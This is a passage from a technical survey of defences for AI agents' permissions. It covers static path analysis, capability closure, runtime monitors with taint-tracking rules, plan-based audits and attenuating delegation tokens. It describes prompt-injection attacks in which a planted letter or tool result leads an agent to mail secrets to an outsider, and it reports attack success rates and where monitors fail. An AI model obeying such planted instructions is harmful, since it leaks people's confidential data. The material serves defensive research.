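A path in the code shows what may be possible, but an attacker may be unable to use it. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) compares three tools that a search for dangerous instructions would flag because they all contain the same instruction to run a command. The first passes on text from the agent. The second replaces that text with a fixed command, which the agent cannot influence. The third accepts the text only if it appears on a list of allowed commands.

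Cui's system, AgentSecGraph, records the evidence around each sensitive operation, including where its inputs come from and which safeguards seem to protect it. Across 67 code repositories, it found 23,866 such operations. It found evidence that an input the agent handles could influence the operation in 41.15% of cases, and possible safeguards in 12.88%. The remaining operations may still be within the agent's reach, because the system traces data only locally and analyzes JavaScript less thoroughly than Python.

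In a separate test, Cui reproduced 22 behaviours that involved sensitive operations. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was still awaiting disclosure, and safeguards protected the other 20 under the conditions tested. Counting dangerous operations would therefore greatly overstate the number of vulnerabilities in this group, but the 22 came from an early pilot group, so they can't give a general rate of false alarms. The analysis doesn't determine which account an agent runs under or what that account may do, and a permission audit needs both. The paper is a single-author preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

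In *AGENTLENS*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further and run the agent. They first build a graph of its components, add known weaknesses and built-in defences, and select paths from outside input to a sensitive operation. They then put the agent through realistic conversations in a test environment, with its defences in place, and check whether it does something harmful.

Lv and colleagues tested five popular coding agents with AGENTLENS. It selected about 14 paths per agent and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities in total, equal to 62.86% of the number of paths. Twelve now have entries in the public CVE register of software vulnerabilities. On a sixth program, Langflow, AGENTLENS confirmed 11 vulnerabilities, while Agent Audit, a purely static tool, led to none. Lv and colleagues explain that static analysis can't determine whether the model's plan will ever reach a weak tool or whether a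 defence will stop it on the way.

Running the agent removes false alarms but gives up some of the coverage that made static analysis attractive. A test that triggers a vulnerability proves the path is real, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the path is safe, because the model may choose differently next time or an attacker may find better wording. An auditor who wants the worst case would have to keep the paths that the tests did not trigger on the list, and use the tests only to decide which paths to fix first.

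### Capabilities that are harmful only together

All these systems search for paths in a graph. An ordinary arrow means that one thing is enough to lead to another, but Ana's leak needs both the salary data and a way to send it out. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proposes a model based on a directed hypergraph, in which a rule can have several preconditions. Each rule has a set S of preconditions and a set T of results, and it fires only when every item in S is present.

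Suppose an agent starts with a set of capabilities A. Its closure, written cl(A), is the smallest set C that meets two conditions:

- C contains everything in A.
- For every rule, if C contains all the preconditions S, then it also contains all the results T.

The auditor computes the closure in rounds, as in the call-graph calculation. Here a rule applies only once all its preconditions are met, whereas in the call graph a single call was enough to pass on a permission.

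Spera's main example has three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, and one rule, which is that u1 and u2 together give f. In Ana's firm, u1 could be access to the salary data, u2 the ability to send mail to any address, and f the forbidden outcome in which a stranger receives that data. One agent holds u1 and another holds u2.

| Starting capabilities | Missing precondition | Closure | Contains f? |
|---|---|---|---|
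| u1 | u2 | u1 | no |
| u2 | u1 | u2 | no |
| u1 and u2 | none | u1, u2 and f | yes |

Each agent is safe alone, but together they can leak the salaries. Spera calls this the non-compositionality of safety. An auditor who approved the two agents separately would have judged each one correctly and still approved an unsafe system.

Ordinary arrows can't represent this case correctly. If the auditor draws an arrow from u1 to f, the graph shows access to the salary data as enough to cause the leak. Without an arrow to f, the graph omits the leak. In any graph of this kind, if two agents can reach a capability together, at least one of them can reach it alone. Spera acknowledges that an auditor could add an artificial node meaning "u1 and u2", but that node would not be a capability any agent has.

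The call-graph audit listed both permissions for the payroll program, but a person had to notice that they were dangerous together. A rule records that judgement so that a computer can apply it to any set of tools. Suppose Ana's auditor writes one rule for salaries leaving by mail and another for salaries leaving through a web request. With all five tools, the closure contains the leak. The leak remains if the firm only removes http_post, because the agent can still send mail to anyone. It also remains if the firm keeps http_post and limits send_mail to the department heads. The leak disappears from the closure only when the firm makes both changes.

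The calculation is fast. Each rule has a counter that starts at its number of preconditions. Whenever the program adds a capability to the closure, it subtracts one from the counter of every rule that needs that capability, and a rule fires when its counter reaches zero. Spera gives the running time as O(n + mk) for n capabilities and m rules with at most k preconditions each. For 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules with up to four preconditions each, that is on the order of 21,000 basic steps.

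### Errors and assumptions in the theory

The proof about u1 and u2 is correct, and Spera agrees that the underlying mathematics is old. Logicians studied the same kind of rule, called a Horn clause, in the 1970s, and security researchers have long known that harmless-looking privileges can combine into dangerous ones. Spera's contribution is to apply these ideas to agents. But some of the paper's further claims do not hold up.

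A set of capabilities is minimally unsafe if it leads to a forbidden outcome but becomes safe when any single capability is removed. A firm can use these sets to identify which combinations it has to break up. Spera's own algorithm provides a fast way to check whether a given set is minimally unsafe. The auditor computes the closure of the whole set to confirm that it is unsafe, then recomputes it with each capability removed in turn. For a set of ten capabilities, that takes 11 runs. Yet Spera states that this problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method exists unless P equals NP, and most computer scientists doubt that it does.

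Listing every minimal unsafe set can still be impractical. Suppose a forbidden outcome needs ten intermediate results, and either of two tools can supply each one. Each minimal unsafe set contains one tool from each of the ten pairs, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, such sets. With 20 pairs, there are more than a million. An auditor who only wants to know whether one particular system is safe can skip the list and compute the closure of all its capabilities together.

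Spera also claims that closure gain is submodular, meaning that a new capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. The three-capability example contradicts this. Starting from an empty set, u1 alone gives a closure of size 1, and so does u2 alone, but together they give a closure of size 3. Adding u2 to the empty set therefore gains one capability, while adding it to u1 gains two. The paper's definition allows an empty starting set, so this case is valid. The guarantees that Spera derives from submodularity therefore have no valid proof.

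The same example disproves Spera's lemma about which capabilities an agent can safely acquire next. According to the lemma, any safe addition must be the one missing precondition of some rule. But an agent that starts with nothing can safely acquire u1, even though the only rule is missing two preconditions before that. The paper's proof that its map of safe acquisitions is complete depends on the lemma, so that proof also fails.

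Spera also estimates how often joint preconditions occur in practice. Of 900 recorded tool sequences from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained at least one (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). For ToolBench, an automated rule inferred the dependencies, and two people checked it by labelling a tenth of the sample by hand. The same team processed both benchmarks, and a planned replication on two others had no results when the paper appeared. The 42.6% also includes ordinary dependencies, such as a booking that needs both a price and a visa check. The result suggests that joint preconditions are common in agents' work, but it doesn't measure how often they lead to harm.

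The closure is only as complete as its rules, which someone has to know beforehand. Suppose Ana's firm has removed http_post and limited its mail tool to the department heads, but one head automatically forwards all mail to a private account. If no rule covers forwarding, the closure does not contain the leak. Spera states in the abstract how many recorded runs would be enough to learn the rules, but lists that as an open problem in the section on future research. Rules learned this way would also cover only the combinations that appeared in the recorded runs, which is the weakness researchers hoped to avoid by auditing before deployment.

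Capabilities in this model never expire, a limit it shares with the call-graph calculation. The auditor also can't represent a safeguard as one more capability, because adding a capability never makes a set safer. The auditor has to change the rule instead, so that a leak requires the salary data, outside mail and Ana's approval. Even then, once the approval is in the closure, it stays there and covers every later message. The closure is also the same whether an agent has read the ledger or could read it but hasn't, so an auditor needs a record of what the agent has done to tell the two cases apart.

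## The view that each action should be checked against what has already happened

Two runs of Ana's agent could produce the same email, even though she wanted it sent in only one of them. In one run, Ana asks the agent to send the salary totals to Northgate, an outside accounting firm. In the other, she asks only for a summary of her mail, which includes a letter from Northgate with instructions to send the totals. An audit of the code before deployment can establish that the agent is able to send such an email, but that is true in both runs. Only a record of the run can show whether the request came from Ana or from the letter.

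Some researchers therefore want to check each action just before it happens, using what has happened so far in the run. This requires a reference monitor, a component outside the agent that allows or blocks each action before it takes effect. The idea goes back to the early 1970s. Surapani and colleagues argue that the natural place for the check is the tool call. At that point, the monitor can examine who delegated the authority the agent is using and whether the content behind the call was allowed to prompt it. A broad credential issued to the agent at the start doesn't establish either of these for a particular call.

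### The event graph

*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) implements this view in a working system called FORGE. Other papers cite it as PCAS, its name in an earlier version of the paper. FORGE records messages, tool calls and tool results as events, and works out which events may have influenced others.

This view relies on an ordering called happens-before, which Leslie Lamport defined in 1978 for computers that exchange messages. Within one participant, an earlier event happens before a later one. Between participants, sending a message happens before its arrival. If A happens before B and B happens before C, then A also happens before C. If no chain of these relations connects two events, neither can have influenced the other, regardless of their clock times.

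FORGE turns this ordering into an event graph by drawing an arrow from each event to the later events that may depend on it. When the model writes a message, FORGE draws an arrow to it from every message in the history that the model received. FORGE also links each tool call to its result. When one agent passes something to another, FORGE links the outgoing message to the incoming one. A new message from the user has no cause inside the system, so FORGE attaches it to the latest message that the user could see. Palumbo and colleagues call this last link a convention and don't claim that it reflects a real cause.

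A single chronological log would give wrong answers when agents work in parallel. One of Ana's sub-agents might open a letter from outside at 9:00, while another, which never receives anything from the letter, emails the totals to Northgate at 9:01. A check based on the log would have to treat the letter as a possible influence on the email, but the event graph shows no chain of arrows connecting the two. If each agent has a separate log instead, the check can miss a real influence. When the first sub-agent passes the letter's instruction to the second, the second agent's log contains only a message from another of the firm's agents, with no sign that an outsider wrote the instruction.

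### Rules for untrusted and secret content

Policies for FORGE consist of rules in Datalog, a language in which a computer starts from a list of facts and derives everything that the rules imply. The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". Five rules, modelled on the paper's running example, cover the leak that worries Ana's auditor:

```
Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
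HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The first two rules mark an event as tainted if it brings in untrusted content or depends on a tainted event. The next two rules treat secret content in the same way. Security researchers use "taint" for any label that spreads this way, but these rules use it only for untrusted content. The last rule denies an action that sends something outside the firm if the action may reflect untrusted content and may carry a secret.

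In the earlier example of Ana's request for the salary summaries, the agent reads the ledger, then searches the mailbox for addresses and finds the letter whose author asks for the full ledger. It drafts a message and tries to send it to that author. FORGE's graph contains seven events. The rules add labels in rounds, and each round uses the labels from the one before.

| Event | Depends directly on | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
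|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Ana's request | none | none | none | none |
| 1. Model calls read_ledger | 0 | none | none | none |
| 2. Ledger contents arrive | 1 | secret | secret | secret |
| 3. Model calls read_inbox | 0 to 2 | none | secret | secret |
| 4. Mail arrives, with the letter | 3 | untrusted | untrusted | untrusted, secret |
| 5. Model drafts a message | 0 to 4 | none | untrusted, secret | untrusted, secret |
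| 6. Model tries to send it to the letter's author | 0 to 5 | none | untrusted, secret | untrusted, secret, denied |

The send has both labels after round 1, so the last rule denies it in round 2. Round 3 changes nothing, so the calculation has reached a fixpoint. In the paper's own example, which also has seven events, an agent reads a vendor's document and a sensitive file before it tries to send an external email, and FORGE blocks the email for the same reason.

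Event 4 shows that the rules are conservative. The mail contains no salaries, but the model wrote its search after reading the ledger, so the rules treat the result as possibly reflecting what the model had read.

If Ana had typed the addresses into her request, the agent would have had no reason to open the mailbox. Events 3 and 4 would not have happened, the send would have had only the secret label, and the last rule would not have applied. The rule doesn't cover every leak. If the model misreads Ana's request and mails the ledger to a stranger without any outside prompting, the email contains a secret but is not tainted, so none of the five rules denies it.

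To apply the rules, the monitor holds the call and finds the message that started it. It then waits until the graph contains everything that message depends on, because an incomplete graph might lack the letter. The monitor combines the graph with facts about the action, including its arguments, and about the person the agent is acting for. It confirms that person's identity from a certificate or token. The limits stay in FORGE's policy, whereas a signed grant would carry them in the credential. A denial always overrides a permission, and a default applies when no rule covers the action. If the monitor blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent, which can try something else.

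### A fixpoint over recorded events

FORGE's calculation has the same form as the call-graph audit of the payroll program. Write own(x) for the labels that event x brings in itself, and L(x) for all the labels it ends up with:

L(x) = own(x) together with L(y) for every y that x directly depends on.

In the call-graph audit, P(f) collected permissions from every function that f could call. L(x) collects labels only from events that have already happened, and there are always finitely many of these, so the calculation must stop. It still works when an agent installs a tool halfway through a job, because the graph gains the new events as they occur. An event can depend only on earlier ones, so the graph has no cycles, and a single pass through the events in order would give the same labels as the rounds.

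The result is exact about the recorded dependencies. An event has a label only if a chain of arrows leads back to a source with that label. The audit of Ana's five tools assigned every permission to every tool, whereas in the event graph the email has the secret label only if this run has read the ledger.

However, the arrows overstate real influence. FORGE can't observe which parts of the conversation the model used, so it links each new message to the whole history. Once the letter is in the conversation, everything the model writes from that history counts as tainted, even a reply that ignores the letter. Extra arrows can make FORGE block harmless actions, but missing arrows are more dangerous because the policy can't account for influence that no arrow records.

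The graph records only past events, so when Ana's agent asks to read the ledger, the monitor can't warn her that the run will end with a blocked email. If the agent has to email figures to ten outside bookkeepers and opens the letter after the sixth email, six bookkeepers will have received their figures and FORGE will block the emails to the other four. Before deployment the graph has no events, so an auditor can't use it to find out whether the agent could ever leak the ledger.

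An auditor can study the rules before the run. Palumbo and colleagues describe checks for contradictions, for redundant rules and for the conditions under which a policy would block a sensitive action. These checks are not always complete when the rules are recursive. They also can't establish which permitted actions an agent will attempt, but the monitor can enforce the policy without that information because it checks each action when the agent attempts it.

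### Attacks and ordinary tasks

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in its tool results. The agent ran on the 2024 model GPT-4o. The researchers tested each defence on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs, and repeated the whole test five times. In all the results below, the system repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which helps keep the model on its task.

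| Defence added | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks scored as successful | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| FORGE with its provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The tool filter has a language model read the user's request and choose which tools the agent may use. The FIDES policy comes from an earlier system and resembles the five rules above but is stricter, because it forbids any consequential action once untrusted content has entered the conversation. The last column excludes attacks that the benchmark scores as successful even though FORGE blocked every call the attacker wanted.

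The provenance policy recovers many of the lost tasks by examining the arguments of each call. In a tainted conversation, the agent may still send an email to an address that appears in the user's request or in a trusted record. The user must also have asked for that kind of effect, so a request to summarise mail doesn't authorise a deletion. If the user identifies the target only indirectly, for example by asking the agent to delete the largest file, the policy finds the largest file in the listing and checks that the agent chose it. A further rule prevents the agent from deleting that file, listing the folder again and then deleting the file that is now the largest.

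With this policy, attackers still succeeded in 10 of 4,745 attacked runs. In all ten, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final answer. FORGE checks tool calls but not the text of the answer, so it could not block these recommendations.

This protection reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 10 points for the tool filter. The filter needs no history and prevented most of the attacks. An organisation would have to decide whether the remaining attacks are serious enough to justify losing another tenth of its agent's work.

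FORGE did better in simulated customer service, where the agents ran on newer models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of the 600 airline trials, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of those. The policy here was each company's own rules on matters such as refunds and baggage, so a blocked call was often a mistake that would have spoiled the task anyway. This probably explains why enforcement helped.

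### Approvals and the order of steps

A record of the run also lets a system enforce approvals. In Spera's closure model, an approval covered every later message once it was in the closure. FORGE can require a particular action to trace back to a particular approval.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on MALADE, a system of five agents that assesses whether a type of drug affects a medical outcome. One agent queries a US database of drug labels. The policy requires it to work for a user with the right role and to obtain approval in the current session before it queries. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With FORGE, none went through. It blocked 40 attempts, after which the agent obtained approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions.

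The test shows that FORGE can enforce an order of steps across several agents. It shows little about human oversight, because the refusal included an instruction for the agent to keep requesting approval until it succeeded.

In another demonstration, FORGE prevents a coding assistant from publishing code until security scans have passed on every recent edit. The scan has to depend on the edit in the event graph, so the agent can't satisfy the rule by scanning the code and then changing it, which a rule that only counted scans and edits would allow.

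In the customer-service tests, half of the monitor's decisions took less than a millisecond. Most of the delay comes from what the agent does after a refusal. Mean running time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds for MALADE trials and from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds for AgentDojo runs with the provenance policy. In a small test with an email agent, it rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1, depending on the policy. That agent leaked top-secret plans in all five attacked trials when it had only a written instruction not to, and in none when FORGE enforced a policy.

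### What the guarantee assumes

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action never runs if the policy denies it, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and gives the policy accurate facts. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the policy itself is correct.

FORGE intercepts tool calls in several agent frameworks and web requests made through two common Python libraries. It does not check data that a tool sends over a network connection opened in some other way, so it could stop the weather tool that leaks credentials only if the tool sent them by a route that FORGE intercepts.

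The monitor's facts are accurate only if its records are complete and its labels are correct. If one step starts several tasks at once, and FORGE doesn't monitor them individually, the monitor may reach a verdict before all their messages are in the graph. Somebody also has to decide which sources are untrusted and which are secret. If Ana's firm marks its mailbox as trusted, the letter will never taint anything.

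Writing a correct policy can be hard, even from a clear text. The researchers had a language model translate the airline's written policy into Datalog five times, then ran each version 15 times on tasks the model had not seen during translation. Two versions succeeded every time, as the handwritten policy did, but the worst succeeded in 10 of its 15 runs. Seven of the eight total failures came from one task, where the rules blocked a legitimate cancellation.

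The main fault was a rule that required a valid reason for every cancellation, whereas the airline requires one only when the customer relies on travel insurance. The model had checked its rules against recorded runs, but all three attempted cancellations in those runs broke the airline's policy, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have matched the record.

### Checking one call at a time

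Simpler systems examine only the current call. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the name and arguments of each tool call, so Ana's firm could allow send_mail only for a fixed list of recipients. Palumbo and colleagues cite results in which Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 41% to 2%. Those figures come from a different experiment, so they don't show whether Progent is better or worse than FORGE.

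A fixed rule about single calls can't distinguish between the two Northgate emails, because it always gives identical calls the same verdict. The firm can allow all such emails or none. That may be enough if nobody at the firm ever has a reason to send salaries outside, but Ana sometimes does.

Progent can also revise its rules during a run. After a tool call, a language model judges whether the result warrants changing the restrictions, and can then rewrite them. This lets the rules reflect some of what has already happened, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that an instruction planted by an attacker in a tool result could lead the model to loosen them. Progent also doesn't check the agent's text output, the same gap that allowed the hotel recommendation in FORGE's tests.

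*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources instead of tools. For example, a user can let an agent read the calendar for June 2026, and the same permission applies whether the agent uses an API or a web browser. For each call, the application lists the permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the agent has, and the call goes ahead only if nothing remains. If a call needs access to the calendar for January and February but the agent has access only to January, February remains and AC4A blocks the call.

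The check works only if the subtraction is correct. Sharma and Grossman write that the check remains sound as long as the subtraction never returns anything outside the original need. That condition is too weak, because a function that always returned nothing would satisfy it and let every call through. The function must also never leave out a resource that the agent needs and lacks.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A on a game and on a flight booking that involves a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. In the booking, AC4A blocked a request for July when the agent had permission only for June, and a new calendar entry when the agent could only read the calendar. They don't measure how many attacks AC4A stops or how many ordinary tasks it prevents. Permissions stay in force until someone removes them, so an agent that receives permission to change one appointment could later delete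 another on the same day. If Ana has granted access to both the ledger and outside mail, AC4A has no rule about using them together.

### Checking against a plan

A monitor can also compare the run with a plan made before the agent read anything from outside. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) has a language model read the user's request and the list of available tools once, then produce a graph of the steps the task should need. Each step names the tools it may use, and may also limit their arguments or require another step to come first. Ordinary code then checks each call against the graph in a few millionths of a second. The letter in Ana's mailbox can't add a step, because the graph existed before the agent opened the letter.

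Shavit tested the method on recorded AgentDojo runs of an early version of GPT-4o. The results below come from 76 tasks he held out when designing the system.

| Checks applied | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | not applicable |
| Tool must be in the plan | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Tool and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| Tool, arguments and order | 3.3% | 40.4% |

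The final check, on the order of actions, stopped about two more attacks in every hundred but flagged a further 7.5% of ordinary tasks. Agents often do legitimate work in an order that differs from the plan, and at least 15% of the ordinary tasks needed a tool missing from the plan.

Shavit recovered some of these tasks by letting the agent read the user's own data without a check. He reasons that such a read does no harm until the agent writes or sends something, which the system still checks. With this exception and the checks on tools and arguments, the system blocked 8.8% of ordinary tasks, and 4.3% of attacks got past it at the harmful step. He then had a second language model review the remaining flagged calls without seeing any tool results. In one run, the second model cleared 7 of 28 legitimate calls and none of 226 harmful ones.

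These figures come from replays, in which a blocked agent never tries anything else. An attacker's instruction might lead a live agent to try a different tool, so the replays may overstate the protection. They may also understate how many ordinary tasks an agent could still complete after a block. When Shavit tried a live test with GPT-5.2, the agent ignored the planted instruction in all 20 runs, even without a defence, so the test could not show whether a defence helped. A newer agent may therefore gain less protection against this attack, but he did not test attacks designed to defeat the audit.

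A plan is weakest when the request doesn't determine the arguments. In Shavit's tests, 61% of planned steps placed no limit on the arguments. Ana asks for mail to the department heads without giving their addresses, so the plan has to allow send_mail and leave the recipient open. The letter's author could then receive the ledger by email through a step the plan permits. FORGE's provenance policy would block that email, because the address appears neither in Ana's request nor in a trusted record. But FORGE would also block the emails to the department heads if it counted them as external sends and the firm kept the addresses only in its mailbox.

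In both studies, a list of tools chosen in advance stopped most of the attacks without any record of the run. This is partly due to the choice of attacks. Of the malicious calls that Shavit replayed, 80.6% either used a tool outside the plan or came in the wrong order. A defence can have a low overall attack success rate and still do little against letters like the one in Ana's mailbox, which needs only tools that her own request requires.

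## The view that limits should travel with the credential

FORGE keeps its limits in a policy that Ana's firm controls. When her agent asks the bank's agent to check an account number, the bank sees only the request and the credential that comes with it, not the policy or the firm's record of the run. Some researchers therefore want the credential to carry the limits. They also want each agent to pass on no more permissions than it received, a rule security engineers call attenuation.

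Attenuation makes it unnecessary to predict what the model will do. Suppose Ana's grant lets the orchestrator send mail to eight department heads. The orchestrator may start any number of sub-agents, and each of those may start others, in an unpredictable order. None of them can receive a grant to mail a ninth person, because no agent above them has one to give. An auditor who has read Ana's grant knows this before the run starts. The rule limits what each agent may do directly, but it may not limit what the agents can achieve together. It also doesn't apply to a downloaded skill that brings its own credentials, because those don't come from Ana's grant.

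South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a service that receives a request should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. Limits written only in the agent's prompt can fail, and the service never learns of them. For example, a user could paste a credit card number into the prompt and ask the agent to keep to a budget, but it would be safer to authorise the agent at a booking service that stores the card and enforces a spending limit.

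The design builds on OAuth 2.0, which lets an app use someone's calendar without their password, and on OpenID Connect, which adds proof of who the user is. The user logs in with an identity provider, registers the agent there and issues a delegation token for a limited task. A service that receives the token can check it with the same provider. This covers the step from a person to an agent, but Ana's job needs several more steps.

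### A chain of three grants

At 14:00, Ana gives the orchestrator access to the payroll mail account. The orchestrator starts a writer to draft the messages for three departments, and the writer hands each finished message to a mail worker.

| Field | Ana to orchestrator | Orchestrator to writer | Writer to mail worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | read, send | send | send |
| Resource | payroll mail account | payroll mail account | payroll mail account |
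| Allowed recipients | all eight department heads | heads of sales, research and production | head of sales |
| Expiry | 17:00 | 15:00 | 14:10 |
| Depth (further grants allowed) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At each hop, a server compares the new grant G′ with the existing grant G, and accepts G′ only if all five conditions hold:

- operations(G′) ⊆ operations(G)
- resources(G′) ⊆ resources(G)
- recipients(G′) ⊆ recipients(G)
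- expiry(G′) ≤ expiry(G)
- depth(G′) < depth(G)

The symbol ⊆ means everything in the first set is also in the second. The mail worker's grant lies within the writer's, and the writer's lies within the orchestrator's, so the mail worker's also lies within the orchestrator's. The depth falls at every hop, so a chain that starts at 2 can have at most two more grants.

Now suppose the writer reads the letter whose author asks for the full ledger, and the model complies. The writer requests a grant for the mail worker with two recipients, the head of sales and the letter's author. The operation, resource, expiry and depth are all within the writer's limits, but the server rejects the request because the letter's author isn't one of the writer's three permitted recipients. The server can do this without a record of what the writer has read. The writer could ask the orchestrator for a wider grant,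 but the orchestrator can't mail that address either.

The comparison is simple for addresses and times but harder for limits such as "payroll correspondence" and "messages to managers", because somebody has to decide whether one contains the other. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that each field of work needs its own definition of what counts as narrower.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to purposes, data labels, operations, destinations and depth. In its example, an orchestrator summarising a confidential contract may send results to the user or to internal systems. A request to let a formatting agent also send results to an outside web address fails before that agent starts work. The prototype leaves out expiry times.

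### Signatures and verification

The comparison would be useless if a worker could edit its own grant. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) prevents this with digital signatures. A policy engine outside the model signs the first token, which identifies the agent, action, resource, session, declared purpose, expiry time and number of calls allowed. An agent that delegates signs every field of the new grant except the signature itself. If the mail worker changed its expiry from 14:10 to 17:00, the writer's signature would no longer match.

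When the worker tries to send a message, a gateway in front of the mail tool checks the chain from the leaf, the worker's grant, to the root, the token from the policy engine:

1. It checks the writer's signature on the worker's grant, compares the grant with a copy of the writer's limits saved at the time of delegation, and confirms that nobody has revoked it.
2. It does the same for the writer's grant, which the orchestrator signed.
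3. It checks the orchestrator's token against the policy engine's key and confirms that the token is still in force.

The gateway blocks the call if any check fails. It also checks that the worker is the agent that was issued the grant, that the requested action matches, and that some of the call budget remains. It repeats every check on each call and never relies on an earlier result.

AgentCap's grants can narrow in fewer ways than Ana's. A child grant keeps its parent's action and resource, and only the call budget, lifetime and depth can shrink. The policy engine separately checks whether a protected argument value, such as a payment recipient, is supported by a trusted source. It also refuses a token that would complete a forbidden combination with tokens already held in the session, such as access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside.

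If the budget rule only requires each child's budget to be no larger than its parent's, a writer with ten calls could give ten to each of three workers. To keep the total at ten, the gateway must also count the workers' calls against the writer's budget.

In controlled tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated grant or reuse it in an unrelated session. Checking a three-level chain took about 0.15 milliseconds. On AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test FORGE, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively.

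Those larger tests provide little evidence about delegation, because AgentDojo gives each task to a single agent. The improvement comes from the checks on arguments, purpose and combinations. The researchers ran each condition once. They wrote the policies from the benchmark's own task descriptions, so a policy for less predictable work might block more of that work.

### A first grant that is too broad

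Attenuation preserves any mistakes in the first grant of a chain. Tran-Truong and colleagues measured this by changing only that grant. With a minimal grant, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks in their test set. When they added one outside web address to it for convenience, 30 of the 45 succeeded. The other 15 failed only because they relied on revoked grants.

A correct first grant can still permit a leak. In a multi-turn test, Qwen2.5-7B leaked data in 38 of 45 attacked runs without protection and in 9 with DelegateGuard. All nine involved code review, where the agent had permission to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot prevent such leaks if its decisions don't depend on a message's content or length, because a monitor that allows a harmless comment must then also allow one containing a secret. Likewise, permission to email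 the head of sales lets an agent send either a departmental average or the entire ledger.

### What OAuth token exchange records

Most organisations already use OAuth, which has a published standard for passing access along. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) describes how a program trades one token for another that suits the next service. The request contains a token for the person whose access is being used and may contain a second for the program acting on their behalf. If the server records both parties in the new token, it can show that the mail worker is acting for Ana. The standard's term for this is delegation. In impersonation, the new token identifies only Ana, so the service has no indication that another program is involved.

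A field called `act`, short for actor, holds the acting program's identity. Each new `act` can contain the previous one, so Ana's chain would look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-worker",
    "act": {
      "sub": "writer",
      "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the request, and the innermost is the first to which Ana delegated. This history is useful, but under the standard the mail server may base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the server can't refuse the message on the grounds that the writer is untrusted.

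The mail server also can't repeat the subset test. The nested entries identify the earlier actors but don't list their permissions or expiry times, so the server sees only the final scope. The steps aren't individually signed, so the mail server has to trust the issuing server's account of the history. The issuing server isn't required to check that the two tokens it received came from the same job, so it could accidentally join two unrelated histories.

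The standard doesn't require attenuation either. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but leave the choice to each server. The new token is also largely independent of the old one. If Ana cancels the orchestrator's token, the mail worker's token stays valid unless the firm has built its system to pass the cancellation on.

Jones and colleagues set out to define only the request and the reply, and expected others to add rules about trust. A firm with one authorization server could add the missing checks itself, but adding them is harder when the chain crosses into the bank, whose server may follow different rules.

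### Proposals and drafts for agents

*AI Identity* (2026), a survey published in April, found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain of agents trace the authorization back to the person who started it. Several proposals try to fill this gap. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a research preprint despite its version number, would require systems to validate the entire chain and reduce the scope at every step.

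Two further proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind OAuth. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe actors across several kinds of token. A service would consider the person and, ordinarily, only the outermost actor, so most decisions would still not take the writer into account. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles for preserving and checking the chain of actors, which differ in how much of the chain each service can see.

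Both drafts are intended to become standards, but neither was one in early October 2026. McGuinness's April version was due to expire on 1 November, and the June version by Prasad and colleagues on 17 December, unless renewed. Token exchange is already a Proposed Standard, the first formal level.

### Eight requirements for delegation

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assume that an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes. Even then, the agent must be unable to exceed its grant, and a thief must be unable to use the agent's credential from another machine. Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements and compare nine existing standards with them.

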